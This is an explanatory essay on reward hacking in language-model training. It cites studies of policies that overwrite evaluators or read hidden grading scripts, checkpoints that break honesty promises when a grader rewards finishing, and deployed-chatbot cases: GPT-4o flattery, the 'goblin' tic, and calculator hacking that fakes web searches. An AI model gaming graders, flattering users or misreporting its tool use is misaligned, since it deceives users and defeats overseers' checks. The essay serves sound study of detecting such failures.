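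In another experiment in the review, the policy's early attempts to overwrite the evaluator failed and it went back to solving problems, but it later tried again and succeeded. One small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking in 99.9% of its responses and solving 1.2% of the problems. Such relapses were most common when honest reward was scarce. This agrees with the policy-gradient formula, because a policy that rarely earns reward has a low average reward, which gives a single successful hack a large advantage.

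Weak tests were much less dangerous than tests the model could edit. The original tests for MBPP, a standard collection of short programming problems, pass about 15% of the programs that a more thorough set rejects. A manual check found that roughly half of those programs really are wrong. Training on the weak tests inflated the reward but left accuracy on other problems unchanged, and wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 training steps.

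Breadth is a likely explanation for this difference. Weak tests let through different wrong programs on different problems, so the policy can't learn a single habit from them, whereas overwriting the test program works on every problem. Both exploits rely on errors in a program that checks code, and the policy could reach both.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes an exploit that lies between a trick and a poor solution. The task was to find a general rule from examples, such as that trains carrying red cars go east. The trained models instead listed each train's direction as a label. The checker tested only whether the output gave the right labels, so a list passed as easily as a rule. The gap between the reward and real success opened at around step 250, according to *Checking the Checkers*, and one model listed labels on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A list of labels is natural to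 write when the rule is hard to find, so the policy could discover this exploit without luck.

Some experiments deliberately give the model information about an exploit in advance. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* compares two ways of doing this with open models such as Olmo-7B. One puts the information in the prompt, and the other trains the model on synthetic documents, which are artificial texts, before reinforcement learning starts. The worst individual examples of misaligned behavior came from the prompted setting, but some of the models trained on documents misbehaved more often overall. These experiments help researchers study what happens after a model learns to cheat, but they provide much less evidence about how often a model would discover the cheat unaided in ordinary training.

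### Rare to a reader, common in training

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can raise a behavior from 0–0.2% of a model's responses to 40–98% of its responses to training prompts.

If a model shows a behavior in 0.2% of its responses, or one in 500, a developer who reads 50 responses before training has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and could reasonably conclude that the model doesn't do it. A training run of the size that Zhao and colleagues used would sample the behavior about 240 times, even if the rate didn't rise during training.

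A training run can therefore sample behaviors that are far too rare for a reader to notice, and the exploits in this group of runs probably began as such behaviors. A single symbol, a response that stops too early and an edit to a test file are all unusual, but none requires a long chain of improbable tokens. Each also works on many prompts, so rewards on different prompts reinforce the same behavior.

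### Reasoning about the grader

All of these exploits started with a response that the policy wrote by chance. A model that works out what its grader rewards might not have to rely on chance. The probability of writing the kettle string by chance is 10⁻¹²⁰, but a model that had read about it in a description of the reward model could copy it on purpose, with a probability close to 1. A single response of this kind would earn a huge reward, and training would then reinforce it.

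In a December 2026 shortform post, Alex Meinke of Apollo Research distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means taking actions that the designers did not intend but that earn high reward. Reward-seeking means actively reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on it. Either can occur without the other. A model is reward-seeking but doesn't hack if it notices that it could rig the unit tests, decides that a grader would probably catch it, and solves the problem honestly. Zhao and colleagues' collapsed policy hacked without reward-seeking, since a response that consists of "Thought Process:" contains no reasoning.

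Behavior alone usually can't reveal reward-seeking, because a model that seeks the grader's approval and one that aims to do the task well act alike whenever the grader rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two by fine-tuning two copies of a model on synthetic documents that change its beliefs. One set implies that the grader prefers one behavior and the developers prefer another, and the second set reverses these preferences. If the copies then behave differently, each doing what its documents imply the grader prefers, their beliefs about the grader must be affecting what they do.

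They applied this method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that developed its capabilities without any safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest with a supervisor but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
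|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A milder version of the test used preferences about coding style, such as double quotes or list comprehensions. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's supposed preferences more, while their response to users' and developers' preferences, when no grader was involved, changed little. Training that rewarded hacking had a similar effect on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, whose average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

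The documents alone changed the model's behavior, since it acted on the new belief before receiving any reward for doing so. This matters for unsampled errors because training can reinforce only what the policy has already written, and the documents offer a way around that limit.

The experiment demonstrates only half of the route. Højmark and colleagues supplied deliberately false beliefs, so the models did not discover anything about a real grader. Promise-breaking was also common to begin with. The late checkpoint did it almost as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task. Most of the difference between the two copies came from the other one, which became more honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

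One of the example transcripts from Højmark and colleagues comes closer. A model found a hidden grading script among its working files, saw that it checked for certain string-handling code, and added that code to a program that didn't need it. The model would hardly ever have written the code there by accident, but it could read the script. Højmark and colleagues also present the transcript as a selected example, so it doesn't show how often this happens or whether earlier training had rewarded similar behavior.

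In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) made a first attempt to find the same trend in another model. The method showed no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. This was a single course project, and o3's training differed in many ways, so it can't overturn the result for o3. But it weakens the case that reward-seeking follows automatically from this kind of training. Others can repeat the test because the checkpoints and the project's data are public.

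*Physics of RL*, the essay with the toy model, suggests why the two might differ. Its hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely rests on a competition between responses that reason about reward and responses that use task-specific skills. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win by earning more reward from the start or by improving faster with practice. Adding environments helps it further if what the model learns about graders in one environment transfers to others at least as well as ordinary skills do. *Physics of RL* assumes that reward-seeking earns more on average and transfers this well, and it treats every response as either reward-seeking or not. It warns against taking the details seriously and proposes small experiments to measure the quantities involved. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition might contribute to that work.

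A commenter objected that the essay's model leaves out the effort of thinking about reward. If a policy has to learn the ordinary skill anyway, also reasoning about the grader may add nothing. The objection is weaker when graders make errors, because a policy that understands the grader can then earn reward that skill alone would not.

If the hypothesis is right, a general habit could lead a model to exploit rare errors. Training would first have to reinforce reasoning about graders on the many prompts where it helps a little, such as guessing which format a checker expects. The same habit could later lead the model to a large grader error on a prompt where it had never received an unusual reward, even if that error had never come up in training.

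None of this work yet shows a model exploiting an extreme reward error that its training had never sampled. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) doesn't show this either. It presents a model released for testing methods of detecting hidden goals. The model exploits biases in reward models and conceals that it does, but its developers trained it to do so, and the biases are systematic.

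A model can find the loopholes in a test script by reading it, but reasoning is less help in finding the outliers of a neural reward model, which depend on millions or billions of learned weights. Knowing that the grader is a neural network doesn't reveal which twenty tokens would get an undeserved high score. Without access to the weights or a great many trial scores, a model could more easily guess that graders give high scores to confident, well-organized answers. Its reasoning would then lead it back to the broad biases.

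## Deployed chatbots: what observation shows and what it can miss

Developers have traced several habits of released chatbots to particular rewards. The known cases are mostly broad, such as flattery or an overused word that appears in answers on many subjects. These cases are a biased sample of the reward errors that training exploits, because an error becomes known this way only if a developer releases a model with the resulting habit and someone notices it.

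### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

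Within days, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

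A change of weights can reverse the direction of training even if every individual score stays the same. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of a primary score and a user-feedback score, with weight w on feedback. Then

Cov(flattery, total) = (1 − w) · Cov(flattery, primary) + w · Cov(flattery, feedback)

If, to use invented numbers, the two covariances on the right are −0.2 and +0.3, the total is −0.15 at w = 0.1 and +0.05 at w = 0.5. By the covariance rule, flattery should become rarer in the first case and more common in the second. The sign changes at w = 0.4, so if w starts at 0.1 and two changes each raise it by 0.2, either change would be harmless alone, but the two together would be harmful. This fits OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

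OpenAI's tests before release mostly gave good results. The small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the reward also used. If people tend to approve of flattery, it will score too high in both training and the trial.

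The evidence about the cause is limited. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report training the same model without the new signal. It also described the thumbs ratings slightly differently in its two accounts, first as an established part of training and then as an addition in this update.

### A reward for playfulness

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced the source of a stranger habit, ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI counted these words only because a safety researcher had noticed a few of them and asked colleagues to include them in a check for verbal tics. The increase did not look alarming until GPT-5.4, when it became much larger.

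ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is almost 80 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favored the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

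Training applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. This could happen because the model uses the same parameters with and without the prompt. If training adds the same amount θ to the logit of goblin metaphors everywhere, it multiplies their odds by e^θ. With θ at 1.1, a rate of one in 100 under the Nerdy prompt and a rate of one in 10,000 elsewhere would both roughly triple.

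The habit also passed from one model to the next. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, some of which earlier models may have written. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. By then OpenAI had removed the reward and filtered its data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that OpenAI published its explanation days after this instruction became public.

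The error resembles the overrated stock phrase from the earlier examples. OpenAI says a single goblin metaphor can be charming, and a judge who gives it a small bonus may be right about that answer. The metaphor becomes a problem when it is repeated across many answers, which a reward model can't detect if it scores each answer separately. *The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly defines verbal tics as formulaic expressions that appear with disproportionate frequency, and links their rise to alignment training.

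### Searches that were really sums

GPT-5.1 also sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Users would have had more trouble spotting this habit. In a December 2025 post that Jayjader quotes on a forum, OpenAI attributes calculator hacking to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and says the behavior made up most of GPT-5.1's deception after release.

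This was a programming error, not a flaw in a learned reward model, but it was as broad as the tricks that fooled judges on nearly every question, because many prompts involve some arithmetic and opening the browser is an ordinary action for the model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 lists a test for the behavior, which OpenAI calls using the calculator tool to avoid citations.

Calculator hacking continued after it was named. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured it in about 11 of every 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 35 for GPT-5.4. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, could read the models' private reasoning, which helps to show whether a model meant to search or only to calculate. A user without that access sees an answer that may well be correct.

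### Flattery and length in newer models

Developers now publish some measurements of flattery, but they use different tests. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports how often a model adopts a wrong answer suggested by a user who admits to being unsure. The rate was 7% for Grok 4, then 19% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 23% without it. In its launch announcement, xAI says that it used reinforcement learning to optimize Grok 4.1's style, personality and helpfulness, with other AI models supplying the reward. That reward may have caused the increase, but xAI doesn't give a cause. xAI also says that it trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic and that this worked, so the published rates can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of that training.

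Anthropic used an automatic classifier to study real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier judged whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reports sycophantic behavior in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The overall rate therefore understates the problem in those two topics. The figures cover only requests for guidance, so they can't be compared with xAI's.

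Anthropic responded by training Claude on artificial conversations about relationships, built around kinds of pushback that tend to make it give in, such as criticizing its first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude writes two responses to each conversation, and a separate instance of Claude grades them on how well they follow Anthropic's written principles. This should make flattery covary negatively with reward, provided the grader isn't also swayed by one-sided stories.

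Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in OpenAI's data, but general flattery was not one of them. The two closest kinds both became more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Encouraging harmful emotional dependence rose from about 13 to 32 per 100,000 turns, and reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs rose from about 3.5 to 5.2. They did not trace either increase to a reward.

Recent evidence about length is weaker. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, OpenAI says its new models do better on demanding tasks while using fewer output tokens. Output tokens usually include a model's hidden reasoning, so this doesn't show whether the answers people read are less padded.

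### What users and auditors can see

Suppose a chatbot, like the low-KL policies that closely resemble their base policy, produces an extreme response once in 100,000 answers. Someone who reads 20 answers a day for a year has about a 7% chance of seeing one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. If each received ten answers a week, about 50,000 extreme responses would reach users every week. Almost no one would see two, and those who saw one would probably take it for a random glitch.

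Developers can search much more systematically. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an older model, have a new model write the next response, and use an automated audit to look for unfamiliar misbehavior. They repeat the audit on real conversations after release. They found no new type of misbehavior in about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4.

Williams and colleagues state a detection limit of about 0.003%, or one in 35,000. They assume that the audit recognizes any new type of behavior that appears at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new types. A behavior at the limit would appear about 20 times on average, so it would very probably reach ten. At one in 100,000, the expected number is seven, and the chance of reaching ten is about 17%. They warn that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation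 of one million. Their audit also looks for misaligned behavior, so it might not count a burst of meaningless text.

So the GPT-5.4 result is some evidence against outliers, at least common ones. If the model had been writing highly rewarded nonsense in one of every 10,000 answers, the sample would have contained about 70 examples.

A broad error can also go unnoticed. People quickly noticed GPT-4o's flattery because an update suddenly increased it. A bias that grows slowly over several models, or that all chatbots share, may come to seem normal for a chatbot. Calculator hacking was broad but hard to see from outside. A page of gibberish is obvious to anyone who receives it, though few people do. Observers' reports therefore depend on how often an error occurs, how odd each instance looks, and whether observers have something to compare it with.

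Sorting a deployed chatbot's answers by reward would expose rare outliers, just as it would in a training log. But ordinary monitoring records answers without reward scores, so a developer would first have to run the reward model on a large sample of them.

### Errors that never reach users

Developers also decide which models to release, and the simplest test would rule out a policy that answers every question with "Thought Process:" or writes only symbols. Imagine 100 training runs, of which 40 develop a broad bias, 40 collapse into gibberish and 20 turn out well. If the developers catch every collapse and a quarter of the biased models, the public gets 30 biased chatbots, 20 good ones and none that writes gibberish. An observer would conclude that training exploits only broad biases, although in this example it exploited rare outliers just as often.

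Deployed chatbots rarely show outliers that dominate a policy's outputs, because developers stop those training runs, and observers miss outliers that stay very rare. A broad bias can affect most answers in a product that people still like, as the GPT-4o trial showed.

Developers have little reason to write about failures they fixed before release. They may lower an absurdly high score, repair the reward model or restart from an earlier checkpoint, and treat this as routine debugging. OpenAI did explain the goblins and the calculator bug, but both had already reached users.

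Even confirming that a chatbot gives a rare response would not show that training caused it. Rare responses become more common very slowly at first during training, so the chatbot may have inherited the response from its base policy.

### What training logs would add

The most useful evidence would be a log of the highest-reward responses from each stage of training, including runs that developers abandoned. It should record each response's prompt, raw score, probability under the base policy and an independent judgment of its quality, and include a random sample from the same stage for comparison. If training was exploiting isolated outliers, the highest-reward responses should contain worthless text that the base policy almost never produced. Broad biases should instead lead mostly to longer or more flattering versions of ordinary answers.

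The log should also record the advantage that the training program used, because a high score doesn't necessarily have a large effect on training. Consider a GRPO run with a million responses in groups of eight. If a thousand of them are extreme outliers, each has an advantage of at most about 2.65, so their total is at most about 2,650. If the other scores are roughly normal, all the positive advantages in the run add up to about 400,000, so the outliers contribute less than 1%. They could still matter more than this suggests if the same trick recurs across prompts.

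OpenAI evidently keeps some of this data, because it compared stored training outputs to find the goblin reward. Its published account gives summary figures but not the outputs or their scores, and its two accounts of GPT-4o don't include training samples either. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* does include examples from reinforcement learning, in which a model considered how its actions might shape future models. But OpenAI chose them to illustrate themes, such as adding warnings with training in mind or asking for a negative reward, so they can't show what the highest-scoring responses in the run looked like.

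Outsiders can do part of the work with open models. With checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, such as the Olmo 3 pair that vigji used, anyone can calculate how much more probable training made a given response:

log p(y | x) after training − log p(y | x) before training

A large increase in the probability of a worthless response would be a warning sign even if the response were still too rare to appear in a sample. But testing for an increase requires a candidate response, and the training logs are the most obvious place to find one. The rewards in that stage of Olmo 3's training also came from checking answers, so we would learn little from the comparison about outliers in a learned reward model.
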